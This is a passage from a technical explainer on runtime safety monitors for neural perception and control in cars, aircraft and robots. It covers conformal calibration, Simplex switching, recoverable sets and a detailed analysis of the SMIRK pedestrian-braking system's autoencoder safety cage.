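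If episodes are exchangeable, one calibration covers every rule in the family at once. For the published results, the team calculated a tighter margin for each rule from the stored errors, without collecting new data.

The team compared the 70-score monitor with a rolling monitor that estimates the seven current quantities and remembers past estimates. The table shows the margins for a rule that the front must stay clear, with a target of 90%. The second scene uses recorded traffic from the self-driving company Waymo, redrawn as simple overhead images. Neither experiment tests a monitor on real camera pictures.

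| Scene and period | Margin, 70 scores | Margin, rolling |
|---|---|---|
| Junction, 1 step | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Junction, 16 steps | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| Waymo, 1 step | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Waymo, 16 steps | 1.91 | 2.94 |

The rolling monitor's margin has to cover the worst error at any step in the rule's period, so it grows as that period gets longer.

These margins hold for one randomly chosen moment in an episode, but a supervisor has to be right throughout a journey. That stronger guarantee raises the 70-score margin in the last row from 1.91 to 8.78 and lowers the share of moments that the monitor can certify as safe from 85.5% to 40.7%. For one rule that combines three safety-critical quantities, the share falls from 2.6% to zero, although the rule held 34% of the time.

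### When danger is rare

A serious problem with the weaker guarantee is that a monitor can reach 90% overall while doing badly on dangerous moments, which are rare, like the small group in Angelopoulos and Bates's example. On the Waymo data, one of the rules held 96% of the time, and 98.5% of the 70-score monitor's safe verdicts were correct. But the monitor also certified as safe 31.9% of the moments when the rule was broken.

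The remedy is to calibrate on the dangerous cases separately. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, for vision-language models that judge whether a simulated car's planned path will lead to a collision within 2.5 seconds. They aimed to miss at most 10% of the unsafe paths and gave more weight to calibration scenes that resembled the current one.

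| Monitor | Unsafe frames flagged | Safe frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model, uncalibrated | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen model, one threshold for safe and unsafe cases | 70.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen model, separate thresholds | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos model, uncalibrated | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos model, separate thresholds | 88.4% | 44.5% |

Calibration came close to the target, even though the test scenarios were new and the assumption behind the guarantee may not have held. It did so by making the monitor raise alarms very often. With the Qwen model, about three in four alarms were false, and a car that braked at each one would be undrivable. Calibration can reduce missed dangers at the expense of more false alarms, or the reverse, but reducing one without increasing the other requires better underlying judgement.

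### Does a learned monitor bring the problem back?

If the supervisor contains a neural network, engineers cannot verify it any better than the network it supervises. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) make this argument about self-driving cars in *Certified Control*. They argue that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and catch the dangers it is meant to catch, but that a monitor with its own perception cannot do all three. For example, a laser scanner in snow picks up reflections from the flakes. A simple monitor that brakes when 10% of the readings show something close might stop for snow, while one that waits for 90% might hit a motorcycle. Telling snow from motorcycles takes complex software, which would make the monitor hard to verify.

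A learned monitor needs to catch the supervised network's mistakes, which it may not do if both fail on the same images. Its narrower task and measurable error rate are only limited reasons to trust it. Deciding whether a gripper holds an object is a smaller job than controlling the arm, but the *FailBench* results show that a yes-or-no question can still be hard. A calibrated threshold comes with a stated failure rate, but engineers can measure the supervised network's error rate on labelled cases just as well, so measurability alone does not make the monitor more trustworthy.

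The rates are also modest. The target in the experiments above is 90%, whereas the York lane-keeping case allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour for the whole car. A learned monitor at this level could justify a minor precaution, such as slowing down or taking another picture, but it could not be the only basis for the safety argument.

Jackson and colleagues propose leaving perception to the main system and having the monitor check its evidence. To drive on, the controller must submit a certificate, a selection of laser readings that the sensor has digitally signed. Each reading shows that the straight line from the scanner to the point of reflection is unobstructed. The monitor only checks that the readings cover the path densely enough and reach far enough. It needs no snow filter because the controller has already picked out the useful readings. The signatures prevent the controller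 from passing off invented readings, but the method still depends on the sensor working.

This approach suits a question like "is the path clear?", for which a sensor provides direct physical evidence. With only a camera, it is unclear what a certificate for "the gripper holds an object" would contain. Using another sensor may be better. In the 15 real-robot episodes, Kapoor and colleagues took their ground truth for *holds* from the gripper's position sensor, counting the gripper as holding something when it was more than half closed. A supervisor on that robot could read the same sensor, but it would also need a force sensor to detect when the gripper had closed on nothing.

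## What the system does after a violation

Each response to a violation relies on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, so a response that suits a factory robot may be dangerous for an aircraft.

| Response | What it assumes | Where it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | Someone is attentive and has time to act | The person is incapacitated, or the danger is a fraction of a second away |
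| Discard the output | A good output will follow soon | The fault persists, as with a dirty lens |
| Hold the last good value | Little has changed since then | The vehicle is fast or the road bends |
| Limit the command | A safe command exists close to the one requested | The limits conflict, or the vehicle needs a completely different manoeuvre |
| Switch to a simpler controller | That controller can recover from the present state | The switch comes too late, or both controllers use the same faulty sensor |
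| Stop | Standing still is safe | The aircraft is in flight, or the car is in a fast lane |

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a case from May 2016 in which alerts had no effect. A student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the F-16 went into a dive. A cockpit alarm sounded "altitude" and then "pull up", and an instructor in another aircraft told the pilot three times by radio to recover. The F-16's automatic collision-avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

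The system often replaces a discarded output with the last good value. This is safe only briefly, for at most 0.94 seconds under the York lane-keeping requirements.

Limiting a command keeps it as close as possible to what the network requested. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, analyse a hypothetical flight test in which a network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. If the network requests the command *u*_des in state *x*, their supervisor sends

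*u*_act = the *u* that minimises ‖*u*_des − *u*‖², subject to *BCᵢ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0 for every *i*

Each *BCᵢ* is a barrier constraint, which restricts how fast the aircraft may approach one of its limits. In a constructed example, the two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, and the wingman's closing speed may be at most a tenth of the remaining margin per second. When they are 100 metres apart, the margin is 70 metres, so the supervisor reduces a requested closing speed of 10 metres per second to 7 but leaves a request for 5 unchanged. At 50 metres apart, the limit is 2 metres per second. If the lead aircraft is close ahead and the edge of the permitted airspace is close to one side, there may be no command that satisfies every constraint.

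### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture switches to a simpler controller. It dates from the late 1990s and has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a verified fallback, and verified decision logic that chooses between them. On each cycle:

1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. The decision logic predicts the state that this command would lead to.
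3. It checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If so, it passes the command to the actuators. Otherwise it sends the fallback's command.

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes how the standard's second edition applies this design to aircraft. The monitor, switch and fallback need the assurance level that the network's job would normally require. Every operating point needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the engineers must develop it or forbid operation at that point.

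### Switching while the fallback can still recover

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no fallback can save it. The supervisor therefore has to act before the system leaves the states from which the fallback can recover. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of states *R* recoverable if

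- no state in *R* is unsafe, and
- from every state in *R*, the fallback's next step leads to another state in *R*.

The supervisor uses the high-performance controller only when that controller's next step also keeps the system in *R*. A system that starts in *R* therefore never leaves it, whichever controller is active, and so never reaches an unsafe state.

In a constructed example, a robot approaches a wall at 2 metres per second, and the supervisor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The fallback brakes at 2 m/s², so the robot needs 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. At 1.15 metres from the wall, another cycle at full speed would leave only 0.95 metres, so the supervisor must brake now. A supervisor that only checked for collisions in the next half second would find none, because the robot would still be 0.15 metres from the wall. It would let the robot continue, and by the next check it could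 no longer prevent the crash. Miller and colleagues prove that a longer look-ahead does not solve this in general, because the unavoidable collision may lie just beyond it.

Computing *R* in advance is hard for a realistic vehicle. If engineers have defined a fallback manoeuvre, such as full braking, the supervisor can instead simulate that manoeuvre from the predicted state on each cycle.

Switching at the edge of *R* is safe but can be too cautious. If the fallback can only brake, the supervisor may stop a car that the network would have steered safely around an obstacle. To reduce such interventions, Miller and colleagues trained the decision logic by reinforcement learning, with a reward for using the untrusted controller and a very large penalty for reaching an unsafe state. In simulations of vehicles and aircraft following a leader, the learned logic caused no safety violations and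 often used the untrusted controller over 50% more than the alternatives, though a conventional method used it more in two of the five scenarios. The learned logic is itself a neural network with more than 500,000 parameters, and the safety theorem covers an optimal policy, which training is not guaranteed to find.

### Returning control to the network

The supervisor can safely return control to the network once its next command would keep the system in *R*. If the supervisor does so immediately, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. The fallback slows the robot and gains a little margin, the network speeds up and uses up that margin, and the fallback takes over again. In Miller and colleagues' model this is still safe, but a real vehicle would jerk and wear out its brakes.

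Engineers can prevent chattering by using separate thresholds for taking and returning control. For example, the fallback could take over when the robot's predicted stopping point is less than 0.1 metres from the wall, and return control only after that distance has exceeded 0.5 metres for two seconds. Hobbs and colleagues call a supervisor latched if it keeps control until criteria like these are met.

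The network may still be unreliable after the system regains the margin. In Cofer's taxiing demonstration, the supervisor slows or halts the aircraft, but the afternoon shadow that caused the network's errors may still be there. A separate monitor therefore checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, and the system uses the result to decide whether to recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT. If this monitor is wrong, the position monitors can intervene again.

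The taxiing supervisor also applies the recovery condition. It uses the aircraft's braking profile to predict where the aircraft would stop, and bases its SLOW and HALT commands on that position. It has three position estimates and uses the one from GPS by default. Errors accumulate in that estimate because it is calculated by adding up velocities, so the supervisor resets it using the vision estimate. It uses inertial measurements only if both of the others fail.

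The Collins team used formal specifications to generate the logic that selects a monitor and a command, along with a proof that the logic is correct. The proof does not show that the position estimates are accurate. In a second test, the team trained the network only on afternoon images and ran it at noon, and the supervisor again kept the aircraft safe.

### When perception is the part that fails

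The decision logic has to know the system's state, but a perception network may report that state wrongly. Perception Simplex addresses this for cars by giving the supervisor its own obstacle detector, a conventional program that uses a laser scanner. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain that the program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

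*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the program. This range determines the maximum speed at which the car can stop in time. With constructed values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.2 metres, the program detects a 0.7-metre obstacle from 50 metres. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car can stop within that distance from about 25 metres per second. For a 0.4-metre obstacle, the range falls to 20 metres and the safe speed to about 14 metres per second.

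If the network misses an obstacle that the program finds, the supervisor brakes to a full stop. It has no information about where the lanes are, so it may also brake for an object beside the car's path.

Synergistic Simplex, published in May 2026, reduces these unnecessary stops by letting the supervisor and the network exchange information. The supervisor first tells the network's planner where the missed obstacle is and asks for a new plan. It uses the new plan only if the plan passes its safety check, and otherwise brakes. The proof that this is safe requires that:

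- the check never approves an unsafe action,
- the car starts in a state with a verified safe action, and that action always leads to another such state, and
- the supervisor operates within the conditions for which engineers verified it.

The supervisor also uses the network's lane boundaries. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. Safety standards normally prohibit a supervisor from using unverified outputs like these. Bansal and colleagues work out which ones it can use without losing protection against a faulty obstacle detector:

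| Output | Example | May the supervisor use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the obstacle detector | Lane boundaries | Yes, because a detector fault cannot spread to it |
| An input to the obstacle detector | Preprocessed sensor data | No, because one fault could mislead both the detector and the supervisor |
| Derived from the obstacle detector | The planned path | No, because this creates a loop that the proof does not cover |

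The guarantee applies only when the lane boundaries are correct. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Let *f*₁ be the probability that the lane fault alone causes a system failure, *f*₂ the probability that the obstacle fault causes one if nothing stops it, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the supervisor. The table uses made-up values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5.

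| Design | Probability of system failure when both functions fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 0.92 |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 0.56 |

Whether the added risk is marginal, as Bansal and colleagues describe it, depends on *f*₃ and on how often both functions fail together. In their experiment, a single network produced both outputs from the same camera and laser data. One bad image could easily corrupt both outputs, even though they count as independent because neither feeds into the other.

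The team tested the use of lane boundaries in a driving simulator, running each case ten times. To simulate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road.

| Result | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Using lane boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
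| Obstacle in the next lane: collisions | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The benefit was therefore fewer needless stops, with no collisions in either case. The driving network could not accept constraints from the supervisor, so the team tested replanning in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. They have not tested both links together. The guarantees also assume working sensors and obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, so they do not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road.

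### Hazards that the supervisor introduces

A supervisor that can override the controls can also cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues used STPA, the hazard analysis based on unsafe control actions, to look for ways this could happen in their formation flight. Some of the causes they found are:

| Cause | Possible result | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong position report | The supervisor steers towards the other aircraft | Check reports against recent history and the aircraft's limits |
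| A mistake in entering the airspace boundary | It enforces the wrong boundary | Make the units obvious and check the values |
| A speed command in feet per second where the aircraft expects knots | The aircraft flies at the wrong speed | Use the same units and format throughout |
| A calculation that overruns its time slot | The correction arrives too late | Finish within part of the slot |
| No safe command exists | The supervisor cannot protect the aircraft | Alert the pilot |
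| Someone switches the supervisor back on when the aircraft are already too close | It starts in a state it may be unable to recover from | Check the separation first and warn the crew |

If the supervisor sent a speed of 500 feet per second and the aircraft read it as 500 knots, this units error would make the target speed about 70% too high. A correct avoidance manoeuvre can also injure the pilot or damage the airframe if it is too violent.

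A missing input needs a planned response too. If the network stops sending commands, the supervisor bases its calculation on the last one it received. If it has never received one, it assumes the aircraft will continue its present manoeuvre. If the supervisor itself sends nothing, a safety pilot on board takes control.

A separate monitor also hands control to the pilot when the aircraft exceeds limits such as its maximum angle of attack. Near a limit, sensor noise could trigger a needless handover. If the display shows the wrong status, the pilot may not realise they need to take control. An aircraft without a pilot would need another fallback in all these cases. Because the flight test is hypothetical, the analysis does not show how often these failures would occur.

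### A verified stop function on a robot

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a supervisor for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot's navigation software runs on the robot framework ROS, and a separate safety system enforces one requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres.

The safety system is a short rule-based program that reads the laser scanner and requests a stop when something is too close. A small program between the navigation software and the wheels then replaces every movement command with zero velocity. Without a stop request, it forwards commands unchanged.

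The team used a model checker to prove that whenever the safety program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers the robot as stopped. They also modelled the override program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the model blocks or forwards commands as intended. This second proof does not directly cover the override program on the robot, which is written in Python.

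The first proof is weaker than the requirement. "Eventually" sets no deadline, because the model checker could not handle explicit time limits. The safety program also records that the robot has stopped as soon as it sends the request, so the proof does not show that the wheels have stopped turning. The 5-centimetre margin is also small, since a delay of 0.1 seconds at 0.5 metres per second would use it up before braking began.

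In a simulated nuclear store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The safety system stopped it so often that the team had to adjust the navigation settings. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit. They do not report the number of trials.

Benjumea and colleagues state that stopping is not always safe, for example near a hazardous location, and that a full safety argument would need to define safe states and recovery procedures. While a stop request is active, the override blocks any command to back away. If the safety program crashes, it sends no stop requests, and the override keeps forwarding commands. Requiring the safety program to send a regular "all clear" message, and stopping when one fails to arrive, would fix this.

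### Freedom from interference

The navigation software and the safety system on this robot share a computer and a laser scanner. Benjumea and colleagues intended them to be independent but lacked the resources. They note that the operating system and the container software, Docker, are not verified to functional safety standards. Even if the proofs are correct, the supervisor could therefore still fail because of the software it supervises.

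ISO 26262, the automotive safety standard, addresses this problem under the name freedom from interference. Engineers must show that a fault in one component cannot spread to another and cause it to violate a safety requirement. For a supervisor and an uncertified network on the same computer, this concerns three things:

- Memory. A fault in the network's software could overwrite the supervisor's data and change a braking threshold from 33 metres to 3. Hardware memory protection can block such writes.
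- Timing. If the network occupies the processor for 150 milliseconds, a supervisor that should run every 20 milliseconds misses several checks. Engineers can reserve time slots for the supervisor or give it its own processor.
- Communication. The network could send corrupt, late or excessive data. The supervisor has to check messages before using them and respond safely when they stop.

For aircraft, Nagarajan and colleagues describe an input manager, a verified component that checks data before the supervisor uses it. In their design, the network's output went directly to the monitor and switch, but the working group was discussing whether to route it through the input manager first.

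Input checks can reject a malformed message but may accept a plausible wrong value. When Synergistic Simplex uses lane boundaries, for example, a well-formed message could still place an obstacle in the wrong lane. Separate processors do not solve this problem, nor do they help when both systems rely on the same faulty laser scanner. Engineers have to address shared causes of failure in other ways, such as giving the supervisor a different kind of sensor.

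## A worked case: pedestrian emergency braking

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system for a car in a driving simulator. Its code, requirements and test reports are public, so outsiders can follow its supervisor from the first requirement to the last test result. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) describes how a group of Swedish companies and researchers developed it. According to AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, outsiders can read the source code of two other open driving systems, OpenPilot and Baidu Apollo, but cannot study their trained models or data. RISE, the Swedish research institute that led the SMIRK project, warns against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

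The team deliberately kept the operational design domain small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road, on a clear day, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

The team followed AMLAS, the York method for safety arguments, which has six stages: setting the scope of the argument, writing safety requirements, preparing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage ends in a written argument, and the complete case consists of 34 documents. AMLAS requires engineers to verify the model on data that did not influence its training. SMIRK's safety case covers only the learned component, and RISE assumes the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262.

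### From one requirement to numerical limits

SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. SMIRK can violate this requirement in two ways, and each has its own component requirement.

| Hazard | Severity | Can the driver prevent the harm? | Requirement on the pedestrian recognition component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Very high | Yes, by braking | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds |
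| Ghost braking, when no pedestrian is in the way | High | Hardly at all | Reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data |

The supervisor is designed to meet the second requirement. The hazard ratings give some support for this choice, since a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but cannot counteract a sudden full stop. However, emergency braking is most valuable when the driver has not seen the pedestrian, and then the driver will not brake if the system misses the pedestrian too.

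The 4-second limit leaves plenty of room to stop. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in that time, and the stopping distance from the same speed was 33 metres in the constructed braking example.

The team then set numerical limits. The most important one for the supervisor allows at most one false positive within 80 metres per thousand images (0.1%). The team adapted most of the limits from earlier work on pedestrian detection rather than calculating them from the hazards. For instance, it took the required accuracy of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that figure by experiment.

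### Inside the safety cage

Borg and colleagues call their supervisor a safety cage. It has three parts: an uncertainty manager, an anomaly detector and a rule engine. They work together with the radar and the network as follows:

1. The radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is less than 4 seconds, the system fetches the latest camera image.
2. YOLOv5, a widely used object-detection network, looks for a pedestrian in the image. If it finds none, the car does not brake.
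3. If it finds one, the uncertainty manager passes the image to the anomaly detector, which judges whether it resembles the training data.
4. The rule engine applies simple checks based on physics, such as that pedestrians do not fly.
5. The uncertainty manager combines the results. If its confidence is high enough, the car brakes with full force.

The cage acts only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it can cancel braking but never start it. It cannot catch a pedestrian the network has missed, and it adds a new miss whenever it wrongly rejects a real pedestrian. After a rejection, the fallback is the human driver, who carries on driving. SMIRK has no counterpart to the safe track that Henriksson and colleagues proposed in 2019.

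### Rejecting images by reconstruction error

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. SMIRK's version squeezes each image into 1,024 numbers, about 3% of the original amount of data. With so little room, it has to learn what its training images have in common. It should then rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The measure of failure is the mean squared error

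*E* = (1/*n*) Σ (*xⱼ* − *x̂ⱼ*)²

where *xⱼ* is one of the *n* pixel values and *x̂ⱼ* is its reconstruction. SMIRK rejects an image if *E* exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.06 per pixel.

Here is a constructed example with only four pixels:

| Image | Original pixels | Reconstruction | *E* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.22, 0.47, 0.84, 0.41 | 0.0008 | Accept |
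| Unfamiliar | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.58, 0.40, 0.56 | 0.0056 | Reject |

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road altered too few pixels to affect the average. They then tried three ways of cutting out the area around the detected object. The best one stretched the contents of the network's bounding box to the average proportions of a pedestrian. This made the autoencoder better at detecting strange objects, but its input now includes little of the surrounding scene, so it is probably worse at detecting that the car has left its specified conditions.

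### Three design decisions

The team chose the threshold using validation images held back from training. These showed three human figures and a cylinder, the only non-pedestrian object. At a threshold of 0.004, the autoencoder rejects about as many images as there are cylinders in the set. When those numbers are equal, the autoencoder wrongly rejects one pedestrian for each cylinder it accepts. The method thus treats both errors as equally bad, although the hazard analysis had rated a missed pedestrian as more severe. It also relies on very few cylinder images. Cylinders appear in 0.23% of the development images, which would be about 64 of the 27,843 in the validation set.

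The second decision was to switch the autoencoder off for objects less than 10 metres away. At close range, its errors for cylinders and pedestrians overlapped, probably because most training images showed people further off. The team compared cut-offs of 10, 20 and 30 metres. Longer cut-offs separated the two better but would have left the network unsupervised over a greater distance. With the 10-metre cut-off, a car moving at less than 2.5 metres per second towards a stationary object never uses the autoencoder, because the object is already less than 10 metres away when the radar gives its 4-second warning.

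Finally, once the cage has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. The camera takes 10 images per second, so without this rule a cone could get up to 40 chances to pass as a pedestrian during the last 4 seconds. If each image had an independent 1% chance of slipping through, the car would brake for the cone in 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, of encounters. With the rule, the cone has to pass on the first image, so the figure is 1%.

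The rule has the opposite effect for a real pedestrian, because after a mistaken rejection SMIRK will not brake for that person at all. Without the rule, the mistake would delay braking by a tenth of a second, until the next image.

### The internal test

The developers tested the model on two human figures it had not seen in training, a casually dressed woman and a man in business casual clothes, and on two new shapes, a sphere and a cone. Of the 139,526 images, 105,588 fell within the 80-metre range.

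On its own, the network exceeded the 0.1% limit on false positives. It reported 444 within 80 metres, a rate of 0.42%. Cones caused about two thirds of the false positives that came from shapes. The developers had set the network's confidence threshold to meet the limit on the development data, where the only shape was the cylinder. Two new shapes raised the rate to about four times the limit.

Adding the autoencoder cut the false positives to 13, or 0.012%. All 13 were pedestrians, not shapes, and braking for them would have been right. They counted as false positives because their bounding boxes overlapped too little with the true ones. The number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres rose from 173 to 193. Nearly all of them were entering or leaving the picture, with only part of the body visible.

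The false-positive rate is hard to interpret because it is a share of all images, and about 96% of those within 80 metres contained a pedestrian. The network alone wrongly reported a pedestrian in roughly one in ten of the 4,095 that did not. The same network would have had a lower rate on a test set with fewer such images, and might have met the limit without a supervisor.

### The independent verification

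Engineers from another company, who had not helped develop the model, then tested it on new data. The human figures were a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, and the shapes were a cube and a pyramid. The table gives both sets of results.

| Measure | Limit | Internal, network alone | Internal, with supervisor | Verification, network alone | Verification, with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
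| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% as tested | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Number of missed pedestrians, within 80 m | None set | 173 | 193 | 210 | 2,972 |

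The supervisor again rejected every shape, but it also raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, about a fourteenfold increase. All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres, where the car has least time to stop.

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements. It met every limit they tested, but one limit was looser than the written requirement. The requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the component misses a pedestrian in no more than one image, so at most 1% of sequences may fail. The test allowed 3%. With the supervisor, 2.3% failed, which is within the tested limit but above the written one. The network alone would have met both limits easily.

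### Who the supervisor rejected

The verification results for separate groups of pedestrians show where the extra misses came from.

| Figure | Missed by network alone, all distances | Missed with supervisor, all distances | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the increase. The network recognised him better than it recognised either of the others, but the supervisor overrode its output. If he appears in a third of the verification images taken within 50 metres, as the scenario design suggests, the supervisor rejected about 9% of the images of him at that range.

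Borg and colleagues do not discuss this result, but his clothing is a likely explanation. The autoencoder was trained on images of two men and one woman in casual or business dress, so a road worker's outfit would have been new to it. If this explanation is right, the autoencoder worked as designed, because his image did not resemble the training data.

The problem goes back to how the team wrote the second requirement. To prevent ghost braking, the supervisor would have to reject objects that are not pedestrians. The team used a proxy instead, resemblance to the training data. The two agree in some cases and conflict in others:

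| | Resembles the training data | Does not resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Accepted, correctly | Rejected, so the system misses a pedestrian |
| Not a pedestrian | Accepted, so the car may brake for a ghost | Rejected, correctly |

The tests provide little evidence about the lower left cell, because none of the non-pedestrians looked like a person. AI Sweden describes the shapes as grey, and a grey cone is easy to tell from a man in a suit. A shop mannequin or a life-size figure on a poster would have been a harder test. The team also didn't test a deer, although they name animals among the things that might cause ghost braking. They acknowledge that their negative examples vary very little, since only scripted objects appear in the simulator, and they consider it an open question how to specify such examples in synthetic data.

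### Testing the whole system

The team also ran the complete system in the simulator. They varied the pedestrian's appearance, starting point, speed and direction, and the speed of the car. Testing all 2,430 combinations would have taken too long, so they selected 25 scenarios that together include every pair of values at least once. Another 13 scenarios used shapes. The team then repeated all 38 scenarios, randomly changing the numerical values by up to 10%.

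SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in each of the 25 scenarios, as soon as the radar predicted a collision within 4 seconds. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely reduced the speed before impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. SMIRK never braked for a shape, and the repeated runs also passed. The recognition component took a median of 22 milliseconds per image and a maximum of 52, within the required limit of 100.

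These tests were too few to reveal the problem with the construction worker. He appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and three of those started within 50 metres. With repeats, that made six runs at that range. If the supervisor had a 9% chance of rejecting him in each run, all six would pass 57% of the time (0.91⁶).

The shapes were also easier than real objects because the team gave them all the same simple radar signature. The team warns that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

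### The log of erroneous behaviour

AMLAS requires the team to record the model's known errors so that engineers can design a response to them. SMIRK's log has three main entries:

- Partly visible pedestrians. On the verification data, the network missed 165 of 1,031 people at the edge of the picture, and with the supervisor the figure rose to 226.
- Distant children. Beyond 80 metres, the system missed about 24% of them, because a child that far away covers only a few pixels. This is outside the range for which the requirements apply.
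- The autoencoder's poor performance at close range, which led to the 10-metre cut-off.

The log doesn't mention the construction worker, although the team analysed children in detail as the most troublesome group and showed that the system stayed within its limits for them. Within 50 metres, the system with its supervisor missed a child in 249 images and the construction worker in about 2,600. One reason for the oversight may be that the team grouped the results by sex and age, partly to check for fairness, so he appeared in the tables only under "males".

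In the safety argument, the supervisor handles erroneous inputs and outputs, and handing control to the driver is an acceptable response. This covers ghost braking, but not the case where the supervisor wrongly rejects a pedestrian, because the supervisor is then the source of the error.

### How far reconstruction error can be trusted

A better choice of training images might have prevented the rejections of the construction worker, but the method also has a more general weakness. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that some autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct inputs arbitrarily far from all their training data.

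In their simplest case, each input is a pair of numbers. Suppose that in every training example the two numbers are equal and lie between 0 and 1, such as (0.3, 0.3). An autoencoder that can store only one number learns to store the shared value and output it twice. It then reconstructs (50, 50) with zero error, although that point is far from all the training data. It turns (0.3, 0.7), which is much closer to the training examples, into (0.5, 0.5). The mean squared error is 0.04, ten times SMIRK's threshold.

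The proof covers linear autoencoders and one simple non-linear case. SMIRK's autoencoder is more complex, and pixel values cannot grow without limit. But Bouman and Heskes also found the problem in experiments with non-linear autoencoders on real images, including for inputs that fell between two groups of training examples. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) reports that the conditions under which such detectors are reliable are still insufficiently understood.

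Hodge and colleagues, who include SMIRK's autoencoder in their review, also note that reconstruction error is less accurate near the edge of the training data. They report that engineers can improve it by also measuring how far the compressed version of an input lies from the average of the training data. Some of the SMIRK researchers have since tested a distance measure of this kind on real driving images. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) applies it to three networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Rejecting doubtful pixels greatly reduced the risk of a wrong label, but left more of the image unlabelled.

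It is hard to know which method would have worked best for SMIRK. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) criticises driving research for testing a narrow range of detectors, sometimes only reconstruction-based ones, under few unfamiliar conditions.

### Later work on SMIRK

Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) extended SMIRK's dataset in *PCICF*. They judged the original not representative enough of an inner-city junction because every scene has a single pedestrian. They added 104 sequences, called MoreSMIRK, with up to three people crossing from each side, and used them to classify crossings in real video. They suggest that their method could also detect unfamiliar situations on board a vehicle, but they did not test SMIRK's safety cage on the new scenes.

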